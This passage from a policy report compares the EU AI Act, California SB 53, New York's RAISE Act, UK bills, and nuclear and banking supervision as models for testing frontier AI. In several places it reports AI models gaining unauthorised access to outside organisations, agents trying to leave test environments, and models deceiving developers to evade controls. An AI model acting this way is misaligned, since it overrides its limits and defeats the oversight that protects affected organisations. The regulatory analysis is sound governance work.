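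### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It can:

- request documents and other information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92)
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)
- impose fines (Article 101).

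The power to evaluate models comes closest to the testing that AISI does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can use it. The Commission sends the developer a decision that specifies the form of access, the components and the deadline. It can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run a copy), its source code and the computers that host it, up to the full access the developer's own staff have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which probably means disabling safeguards when testers need to measure what a model can do.

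An access decision under the EU AI Act is in substance a firm-specific requirement, since it binds one named company and sets terms for one model. The CMA's power in section 69 of the 2024 Act is weaker, because the firm runs the test and reports the result. The UK Parliament could copy the EU power without the rest of the AI Act.

However, an evaluation by the AI Office is not a routine check before release. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can evaluate a model only if the information it already has is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks across the EU. The second ground is fairly broad. The article does not require an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists, though one would help to justify an evaluation.

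The Commission can act faster than the CMA in an emergency. If it sees a risk of serious damage and finds on first examination that a developer has broken the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, whereas the CMA has to open an investigation before it can make an interim order. The Commission can also make a developer's commitments binding, which the CMA did not do with Apple's and Google's.

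The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 101*. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists refusing access to a model as one of the grounds for a fine. For a company with turnover of £50 billion, the maximum is £1.5 billion, compared with £5 billion under the British Act. The €15 million figure raises the maximum for smaller companies, for example from £6 million to about £13 million for a laboratory with sales of £200 million. This is still less than the £20 million that the CMA's 10% would allow, so a British law would need a higher minimum to make much difference.

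### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before these powers took effect. It published the amending regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that the amendment postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was being negotiated. The amendment also widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

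The AI Office prefers to start with private discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool, with formal powers available if these are not enough. This resembles the CMA's participative approach and similarly lacks openness.

Formal enforcement began on 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. On 11 September, after reporters asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)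 notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case concerned the hack of Hugging Face. The Anthropic case concerned a model that, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Among other questions, it asked developers whether they ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of.

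In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had since asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By then, campaigners and researchers were urging the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines.

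Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts a developer's internal tests. The Code suggests otherwise, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout development, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the statute. If the lawyers are right, the EU's law does not apply to an unreleased model even when it breaks into somebody else's computers. A British law could avoid this dispute by covering models from the start of their training.

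The AI Office may also have too few people. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Uniform duties spare a regulator from writing rules for each company, but its staff still have to read each company's framework and judge whether the tests were good enough.

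The uniform duties did not arrive especially quickly. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The duties applied 415 days later, and the first formal requests came 802 days after adoption. The CMA imposed its first requirement on Google 740 days after the British Act became law on 24 May 2024.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

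Large developers must publish a safety framework covering their approach to catastrophic risk, their work with third parties and the security of their models' weights. These risks include autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. SB 53 makes the framework legally binding, so a developer that skips a test breaks the law only if its framework promised that test.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and it is trivial for the largest developers. They may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

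SB 53 also covers the period before release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials would learn from these summaries about dangers that a test shortly before launch could miss. But they see only what the developer's own assessment found, and they have no power to examine the model.

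Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. A model that escapes and hacks a company without injuring anyone would count only in certain cases, such as when it had deceived its developer to get round controls. Under the EU's Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

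New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53 but shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed a bill with limits of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
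|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much as in California |
| Revenue condition | None | $500 million for the main duties | Much as in California |
| Time to report incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Named test | None | None | None |
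| Officials can test the model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both state laws are vulnerable to federal action, so a company planning several years ahead cannot assume that either will survive in its present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but a court could strike either one down, and Congress could override both with a federal law.

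### How OpenAI and Anthropic filled in their frameworks

Two developers can write very different frameworks under the same duty. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, reaching the "High" threshold required safeguards before release, and reaching the "Critical" threshold also required them during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to investigate and test for them.

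A model with the same hacking ability could therefore have triggered mandatory safeguards at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Their triggers for testing also differed. OpenAI's framework covered every frontier model it planned to release. Anthropic's called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or after six months of further improvements. A model counted as notably more capable if, for example, it used four times as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods.

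METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers and finds many of the same components, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. However, the thresholds and the tests for them differ between developers.

SB 53 has since narrowed the gap on cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance framework that it published for the California law in December 2025. A uniform duty can therefore force every developer to address a subject. SB 53 has done less to align developers' thresholds, because it lets each company set its own.

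Making a framework binding may also discourage ambitious promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a regulator can fine a company only for breaking its own rules, the company's lawyers will want more exceptions of this kind. A tailored requirement would avoid this, because the regulator would write both the obligation and its exceptions.

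### Principles, rules and who they apply to

The choice between uniform and firm-specific duties is separate from the choice between principles and rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examined the second choice as governments were starting to regulate frontier AI. A principle states a broad aim, such as that a system should be safe and secure, while a rule prescribes precise conduct, such as following a particular testing protocol. Rules are more certain and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, while principles adapt better.

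Either can apply to everyone or to a single company:

| | Every firm above a threshold | One named firm |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Test models with state-of-the-art methods (EU AI Act) | Rank search results by objective criteria (Google) |
| Rule | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (SB 53) | Give at least 30 business days' notice of certain ranking changes (Google) |

Drafters can write a precise rule that applies to every company, although critics of uniform duties sometimes blame uniformity for vagueness. Advocates of tailored rules can also wrongly assume that a requirement addressed to one company will be precise. The CMA prefers to start with general requirements, which suggests that addressing a requirement to one company doesn't guarantee precision.

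Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how developers applied them, building regulators' expertise and moving towards rules over time. They based this on several assumptions, including that regulators knew too little to write detailed rules and were better at judging companies' practices. They accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions were wrong.

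The assumption about expertise now looks weaker in Britain than it did in 2024. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised AISI for hiring leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it had no regulation to enforce. A British regulator with access to AISI's staff might be ready to write specific tests sooner than Schuett and colleagues expected. But their worry about rules going out of date is, if anything, more justified now, because models have quickly outgrown AISI's cyber tests.

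### Certainty, coverage and comparable results

Supporters of uniform duties can point first to legal certainty. A developer can read the law before it trains a model, and its investors can estimate the cost of complying. Under a firm-specific regime, a start-up must guess what a regulator might require of it. The EU also gave developers a year to comply before enforcement began.

However, much of this certainty comes from precise wording, and uniform duties are often imprecise. Developers in the EU know that their tests must be "state of the art", but lawyers still disagree about whether the law covers testing before release. A company given a tailored requirement to provide a named version of its model for 20 days knows exactly what to do. Uniform duties are better for companies that have not yet received an order and want to know what they might be required to do.

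The argument about coverage is stronger. A newcomer whose model crosses the EU's threshold has duties immediately, without first being designated. This matters most for a small laboratory that makes an unexpected advance, because a regulator choosing which firms to designate would be most likely to overlook it. California weakens this advantage by adding a revenue condition to some duties. A laboratory with sales of $250 million would have to report incidents there but not publish a framework, however dangerous its model was.

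Coverage also depends on keeping the computing threshold up to date. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. The Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but its drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. An office with 40 safety staff could not examine that many models properly.

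Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A hacking ability that first took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already below California's threshold, would take 10²⁵ after three years, and new models with that ability would then start to fall below the EU's threshold too.

The EU's legislators anticipated some of this. They let the Commission change the threshold without a new Act, and required it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The safety chapter urges it to consider thresholds based on capabilities as well. Those would suit the purpose better, but a developer's duties would then depend on a test result, and somebody would have to decide which test to use.

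Comparable results are the least convincing advantage of the existing laws. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a "High" rating from one company may describe a different ability from a similar rating at another. This makes it hard for customers and officials to compare how dangerous the models are. The open letter that Uuk reported made a related complaint that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and called for officials to build the capacity to check them.

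Parliament could fix much of this while keeping a uniform duty. It could require every frontier developer to let AISI run a small set of common tests, which AISI would replace as models improved. The scores would be comparable because the same testers would use the same methods. A regulator could still write firm-specific requirements for further tests that suited only one developer's models.

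## UK proposals in 2026: the cyber security bill and the calls for an AI safety law

Common tests run by AISI would need an Act of Parliament. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said a law would make developers' voluntary agreements binding. Ministers originally planned a short bill that would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing.

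Ministers put the bill off in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and press reports linked the delay to the government's wish to stay close to his administration. They then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither version reached Parliament. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science department, which had been working on the plans. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes the pressure this put on ministers to explain their AI strategy.

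The government has since tried a different route, adding a clause on AI to a cyber security bill that was already before Parliament.

### What the AI clause covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations from 2018. As Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains, those regulations apply to operators of essential services, in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, and to some digital companies, including cloud providers and search engines. These organisations must protect their computer systems and report incidents. The bill extends the rules to more businesses, including data centres.

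The bill did not clearly cover AI developers. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In May, an MP had asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with AI risks. The minister replied that bringing data centres into scope was partly a response to cyber risk and that the government would keep the matter under review, according to Westminster Brief.

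Accidents with AI agents over the summer seem to have changed the government's mind. Narayan described the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). On 12 October the minister told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gave examples, including ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that affect several organisations and investigate incidents properly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the changes might cover loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight.

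The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the clause, describes much wider powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and punish those that refused.

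These descriptions are compatible, because even a modest aim can require strong powers. Investigators who want to know why an agent broke into a hospital's network may well need to examine the model and run it again. But the clause could be useful for investigating accidents without providing a power to test every new model before release.

Much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act. Telecompaper reports that these will follow, along with an industry consultation. Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them. Using regulations lets ministers change a testing rule without a new Act, and this flexibility is one of the main attractions of the CMA's regime. Because the details are left to regulations, a developer reading the clause cannot yet tell which tests it might face, how long they would take or whether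 they would happen before release.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has moved slowly. According to UK Parliament, the government introduced it on 12 November 2025, and the Commons completed its first round of scrutiny on 16 June 2026. Peers examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September. The Commons was due to consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, just over a year after the bill was introduced. Ministers still have to write the regulations on AI.

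Testing that AISI published in May found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year. A test written into a bill when it was introduced would therefore be very easy by the time the bill passed, which is a good reason to leave the details to regulations.

The timing also limited scrutiny. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill four months before the clause appeared. The Lords committee that examines how much power bills give to ministers had already published its report, on 21 July. Smith complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate the clause. The complaint seems fair, because the clause leaves so much to ministers.

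### Whether ministers could set duties firm by firm

The bill already contains two ways to impose obligations on a named company. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the bill lets each sector's regulators designate "critical suppliers", and Part 4 lets the Secretary of State issue directions for national security. Both are closer to the CMA's regime than to the EU's uniform duties.

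Smith argues that the first route could reach AI developers, because a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company used its model, or a product built on its open-weight model. The argument is more convincing when the developer sells directly to the energy company than when the company buys software that someone else built on the developer's model.

Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have let regulators designate a company that supplied an essential service through intermediaries. They said in an explanatory statement published by UK Parliament that it would allow regulators to deal with dependencies "beyond immediate contractual suppliers", which suggests that the bill as it then stood did not reach that far. A developer that put its model online for anyone to download might have no contract with the energy company, so Smith's reading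 would need the October clause, or the regulations made under it, to cover developers without one.

As introduced, the bill also based designation on the risk of disruption rather than on how dangerous a supplier's technology was. A regulator could designate a supplier if an incident affecting its computer systems could disrupt an essential service and cause significant harm to the economy or daily life. That is a sensible way to identify a company whose failure would shut down a power station, but it would miss a laboratory that had no customers in the energy industry and whose model was very good at attacking power stations.

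The CMA's test of market power has a similar defect. The bill's test comes closer to what an AI regulator would want, because it depends on how much other organisations rely on a service and does not require the supplier to have a high turnover. A combined law could use dependence as one ground for designation and dangerous capabilities as another.

Sector regulators could also duplicate each other's testing demands. A hospital, a water company and an electricity network might all use the same model. If their three regulators each designated the model's developer, the developer could receive three different demands for much the same test. The digital markets regime avoids this because only the CMA can impose conduct requirements. AISI could run one test and share the results, but somebody would have to make the regulators accept them.

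The second route, a direction from the Secretary of State, would avoid this duplication and could be quick. But national security directions suit emergencies, and routine testing is supposed to happen before an emergency starts. A minister would also make the decision, so a developer might reasonably suspect that trade or diplomacy had influenced it.

The bill's penalties suit AI better than the CMA's in one respect, because the maximum fine does not depend on turnover alone. As introduced, the bill allowed fines for the most serious breaches of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If ministers applied this to AI developers, a laboratory with turnover of £200 million could be fined up to £17 million, more than twice what the percentage alone would allow. A company with turnover of £50 billion could be fined up to £2 billion, compared with £5 billion for breaching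 a CMA conduct requirement.

### The demands from Parliament

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, identified three gaps in voluntary cooperation. The cyber security bill could partly close some of them.

| Gap | What the bill could add | What would decide whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | A power to test a platform or make a developer test its model | Whether the regulations apply before release |
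| Disclosure of incidents | Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Whether they cover developers that supply no essential service |
| Action when AISI and a company disagree | Directions on national security | Whether ministers would use them for an ordinary disagreement |

The bill is most promising on disclosure, which ministers also emphasised in October. Near-miss reports would help with firm-specific testing too. If they showed that one developer's agents had repeatedly tried to leave their test environment, a regulator could require that developer to run extra containment tests without imposing them on everyone.

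Some MPs wanted powers over AI systems that could be used after something had gone wrong. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled a Commons amendment that would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, reproduces the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

A shutdown power would be quicker than a fine and more useful against a model already causing harm. It would not help with a model running in a data centre in Texas, or one that thousands of people had already downloaded. Officials would also need to know quickly whether a model was dangerous enough to justify shutting it down. Earlier tests of the model would give them some evidence, so Sobel's power would work better alongside a testing requirement than in place of one.

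### The government's case against compulsory testing

Ministers avoided committing either way during the autumn. On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan's statement to Parliament on 12 October sounded stronger, saying that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models. The accompanying press release promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But for pre-release testing, the minister relied on diplomacy. The government had worked with the companies and the US to keep AISI's access, including at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including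 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was more definite in a BBC interview on 6 December, after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister. He rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

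Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports the Business Secretary's argument that a British law could not make the risks go away. The Business Secretary also argued that a law might lose Britain access to the best models, which companies develop first in the US and later in China. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes Reynolds as saying that this "would be counterproductive".

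The first argument is correct, but it is a weak objection to testing. A British law could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model. Tests required by the law could still let British hospitals and banks learn what the model could do before criminals started using it. Testing can be useful even if it never delays a release, and AISI's voluntary work is based on this idea.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the clause the government tabled seven weeks earlier. If Smith is right about the clause, ministers were asking Parliament for a power to make foreign developers test their models while the Business Secretary argued against a law that would do so. Perhaps they want to hold the power in reserve without using it soon. That would be a reasonable policy, and it would give AISI a credible threat when a developer stops cooperating, which it currently lacks.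 But companies might respond to the threat as well as to the use of the power.

### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Reynolds warned that the loss of access would be counterproductive if it happened. Nobody disputes that, but it is harder to estimate how likely a testing law would be to cause it.

Losing access to the latest models would put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who had them. Two government pilots used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and ministers have decided to extend the programme urgently. Smith also cites a flaw in PHP that OpenAI's tools helped to uncover in October. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use this programming language.

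But the UK had no testing law in 2026 and still lost access to new models several times, because of decisions by Anthropic and the US government. Reynolds can claim at most that a law would have made such episodes more frequent or harder to resolve.

The EU provides some evidence of what happens when a government has these powers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith presents this as evidence that regulatory friction is already delaying British access to models.

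The figures support Reynolds less than they might seem to. Britain had no law requiring developers to submit models for testing, so the 7% must have other causes, possibly data protection rules, online safety rules or companies' own commercial plans. In the EU, which has a much heavier set of laws, 89% of releases still arrived without a delay.

The gap between the two figures is more relevant, and it is only four percentage points. Out of every 100 model releases, four more would be delayed or withheld in the EU than in the UK. The AI Act need not have caused all four, because Apple blamed a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, when it held back its AI tools. Some delays could have nothing to do with regulation.

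However, the research may understate the effect of enforcement. Smith was writing in October 2026, only two months after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies had barely begun to experience the powers that would worry them most, such as compulsory access to a model's weights, so a later count could look worse.

A single percentage also counts all missing releases equally, whether they arrive a week late or never, and whether they are minor updates or the first model able to break into a well-defended network. 7% would be a serious problem if the few missing releases were the most capable ones, but it would hardly matter if they were mostly minor products that arrived a fortnight later.

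The best argument for Reynolds's view is the size of the British market. The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, so a company might accept a demanding test to sell there but not to sell in Britain. This argument is weaker if the British test adds little work. AISI already tests several leading models by agreement, and a company that has prepared a version without safeguards for one government can give the same version to another.

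If a British law banned release until AISI had finished testing, the delay for British customers would depend largely on when AISI could start. Suppose American officials need 15 working days to test a model and AISI needs 20. If both start on the same day, AISI finishes five working days after the Americans. If AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish, as the White House wanted in September, it finishes 20 working days after them. British customers would therefore wait an extra week or an extra month, depending on a decision made in Washington. A law that gave AISI access without delaying release would avoid this wait, though AISI might then publish its warning after the model was already on sale.

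Companies can most easily leave the UK out of restricted releases. Excluding the UK from a general release loses a company revenue, but a company that gives a model to a few dozen trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, can leave out the British ones and lose almost none. Restricted models are often the ones defenders most need, so any testing law would have to treat them carefully, perhaps by letting British partners use a restricted model while AISI was still examining it.

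A developer cannot easily stop British users from downloading open-weight models that are available to everyone else. These models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so Britain would fall behind by roughly that much at most if it lost all access to closed models. That is still a long time for a hospital, for example, to rely on weaker tools than its attackers have.

### Whether firm-specific terms would help

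Firm-specific rules would let a regulator reduce some of these risks. It could allow one developer to begin its British test after an American one, and require another without that constraint to begin immediately. It could ask less of a company that already gave AISI good access. If a requirement drove a developer away, probably only that company would leave, and its British customers could switch to a competitor. A uniform duty that companies found intolerable might drive several away together.

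Firm-specific requirements could also make a developer's threat to leave the UK more effective. A developer that wants an easier test would have to persuade officials to change one document about one company, whereas under a uniform duty it would have to persuade Parliament, or at least a regulator that would have to relax the rule for everyone. It could also remind officials at every meeting that British hospitals depend on its model. The CMA faces similar lobbying, but Google is unlikely to withdraw its search engine from the UK over a rule on ranking.

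A company facing stricter terms than its competitors would have more reason to carry out the threat. If its model had to wait 20 working days and a rival's did not, it would lose British customers to the rival anyway. Google made a similar complaint to the CMA, and an AI developer would surely do the same. The US government might also object more strongly to an order naming an American company than to a general law that covered several.

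Firm-specific terms probably reduce the harm from a dispute but make disputes more likely. A general duty with tailored details would keep most of the benefit, provided the statute also set a minimum period of access. A company could then negotiate how AISI tested its model, but not whether it did. The statute could also excuse a developer whose home government had forbidden it to hand over a model. That exception would have made the law useless to AISI during the American order of June 2026, but it would have spared Anthropic from having to choose between breaking British and American law.

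Under the cyber security bill's critical supplier route, a developer that became subject to testing because an electricity network used its model could avoid the testing by refusing to sell to electricity networks. It would lose very little revenue, and everyone else in Britain could keep using the model, including anyone who wanted to attack the network. Developers could not avoid a testing duty this way if it depended on the model's capabilities.

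## Firm-specific safety supervision in nuclear power and banking

Britain regulates nuclear sites and banks partly through obligations written for each one, which add to the rules that every operator or bank has to follow. It does this to prevent harm, which is not the purpose of the 2024 Act. A nuclear operator cannot avoid safety rules by choosing its customers, because the rules come with permission to run a reactor.

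### Nuclear site licences

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a site licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants in Great Britain. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that each licence names one company and one site and lasts indefinitely. A company can't transfer its licence, so anyone who takes over a power station has to apply for a new one.

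ONR must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it can change them at any time. It typically attaches the same 36 conditions to every licence. They fill fewer than 20 small pages of ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) and contain hardly any technical limits. Many require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for things such as training, emergencies or maintenance. The operator writes these arrangements to suit its own site. ONR can insist on approving any part of them, and the operator then needs ONR's agreement to alter that part.

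This division of labour would suit AI quite well because developers already write their own safety frameworks. A regulator could approve the most important parts, such as the triggers for testing, so that developers could not quietly weaken them.

ONR can also make an operator stop at a "hold point" until ONR consents to the next step. On a new power station, hold points typically include pouring the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, bringing fuel to the site and starting the first nuclear reaction. ONR can also direct an operator to do something, or to stop. It calls these "primary" powers, and they apply to every operator because they are in the standard conditions.

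| Condition | What it involves | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A safety committee of at least seven people, including an independent member. The operator must tell ONR if it rejects the committee's advice | Independent advice before a release |
| 19 | Construction in stages, with ONR's consent between them if ONR asks for it | Consent before a large training run |
| 22 | The operator grades each modification or experiment by its importance for safety, and ONR can halt it | Approved rules on which updates count as minor |
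| 29 | The operator carries out extra tests that ONR specifies and sends ONR the results | A testing requirement |
| 31 | The operator shuts down a plant or process when ONR directs it to | Taking a model offline |

Condition 29 is the most useful precedent here. It gives ONR a general power to specify tests at any licensed site after consulting only the operator, whereas the CMA must consult the public whenever it varies a conduct requirement. A similar condition for AI would let a regulator replace an outdated cyber test in days or weeks. The weakness of Condition 29 is that the operator runs the test, so an AI version would need to let AISI run it instead.

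### Restarting a reactor at Torness

Condition 30 is a standard rule made specific by the dates in each plant's maintenance schedule. It requires the operator to shut down a plant when the schedule calls for an inspection, and it lets ONR forbid a restart without its consent. At Torness in Scotland, EDF's schedule allows each reactor to run for up to three years between one restart and the next shutdown. ONR has approved this part of the schedule, so EDF cannot change it alone.

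ONR's *Torness Reactor 2 Periodic Shutdown* (2026) describes one such decision. ONR had last consented to a restart on 25 July 2022, so EDF had to shut the reactor down by 25 July 2025. ONR agreed to let it run until 9 February 2026 to avoid a clash with other shutdowns and ease the strain on suppliers. EDF shut it down on 19 January, almost six months after the original deadline.

EDF then inspected 20 of the channels that hold fuel in the reactor's graphite core. It found 13 bricks with cracks running their full height, 12 of them new. This was within the range EDF had predicted but above its central estimate. ONR's graphite specialist judged that the cracks did not challenge the existing safety case, the documents in which an operator justifies the safety of its plant. But ONR was already concerned about EDF's ability to forecast cracking, and the specialist said the result would inform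 ONR's continuing work on that problem.

Other ONR specialists examined steelwork, electrical equipment, control systems, mechanical parts and the concrete pressure vessel. On 12 March ONR told EDF that it saw no safety issue that would prevent a restart, and its report recommended consent.

EDF carried out the inspections and ONR checked a sample of the work. This arrangement was enough partly because the safety case already contained limits, so both sides knew which results would be a problem. An AI test also needs a threshold agreed in advance. Otherwise a developer could receive a worrying score a week before release and argue about what it meant.

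The same condition works differently at Sizewell B in Suffolk, which EDF also operates. The reactor shuts down every 18 months to fit its refuelling cycle, according to ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026). In 2026 ONR's specialists looked at the fuel and the steam generators, among other things. An alarm had suggested a loose part in one steam generator, but EDF found neither a loose part nor a clear cause for the alarm. ONR accepted a restart with extra guidance for the operators.

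EDF has different obligations at its two stations because the reactors are different. AI rules could work the same way, with tests that depend on the model as well as the developer. A company's small customer service model would not need the same tests as its most capable coding agent.

### Requirements for a single bank

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Each firm needs permission to operate and must keep meeting minimum standards, known as threshold conditions. The PRA can also add requirements that apply only to a single firm.

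This power is in section 55M of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in the part called *Permission to carry on regulated activities*. The PRA can impose, vary or cancel a requirement if a firm is failing, or is likely to fail, its threshold conditions, if the firm has not carried on a regulated activity for at least 12 months, or if doing so would advance the PRA's objectives. The section requires the PRA to consult the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, but does not require it to consult the public.

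The words "likely to fail" would be valuable in an AI law. They allow the PRA to step in before anything has gone wrong, while the CMA can open a conduct investigation only when it suspects that a firm has already broken a requirement.

Capital rules are the most familiar example of tailoring. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. "Pillar 1" of the rules sets a common minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. "Pillar 2A" adds an amount for risks at the bank that the common formula misses or understates. A bank with risk-weighted assets of £10 billion needs £800 million under Pillar 1, and a 3% add-on under Pillar 2A would require another £300 million. The bank first assesses its own risks, then the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviews the assessment and sets the add-on.

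This process is demanding for small firms. The *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) describes a simplified version for small domestic banks, including easier calculations and self-assessments. A regulator can therefore tailor requirements to lighten the burden, which would be useful for AI developers whose models are just above a threshold.

### Skilled-person reviews and attack tests

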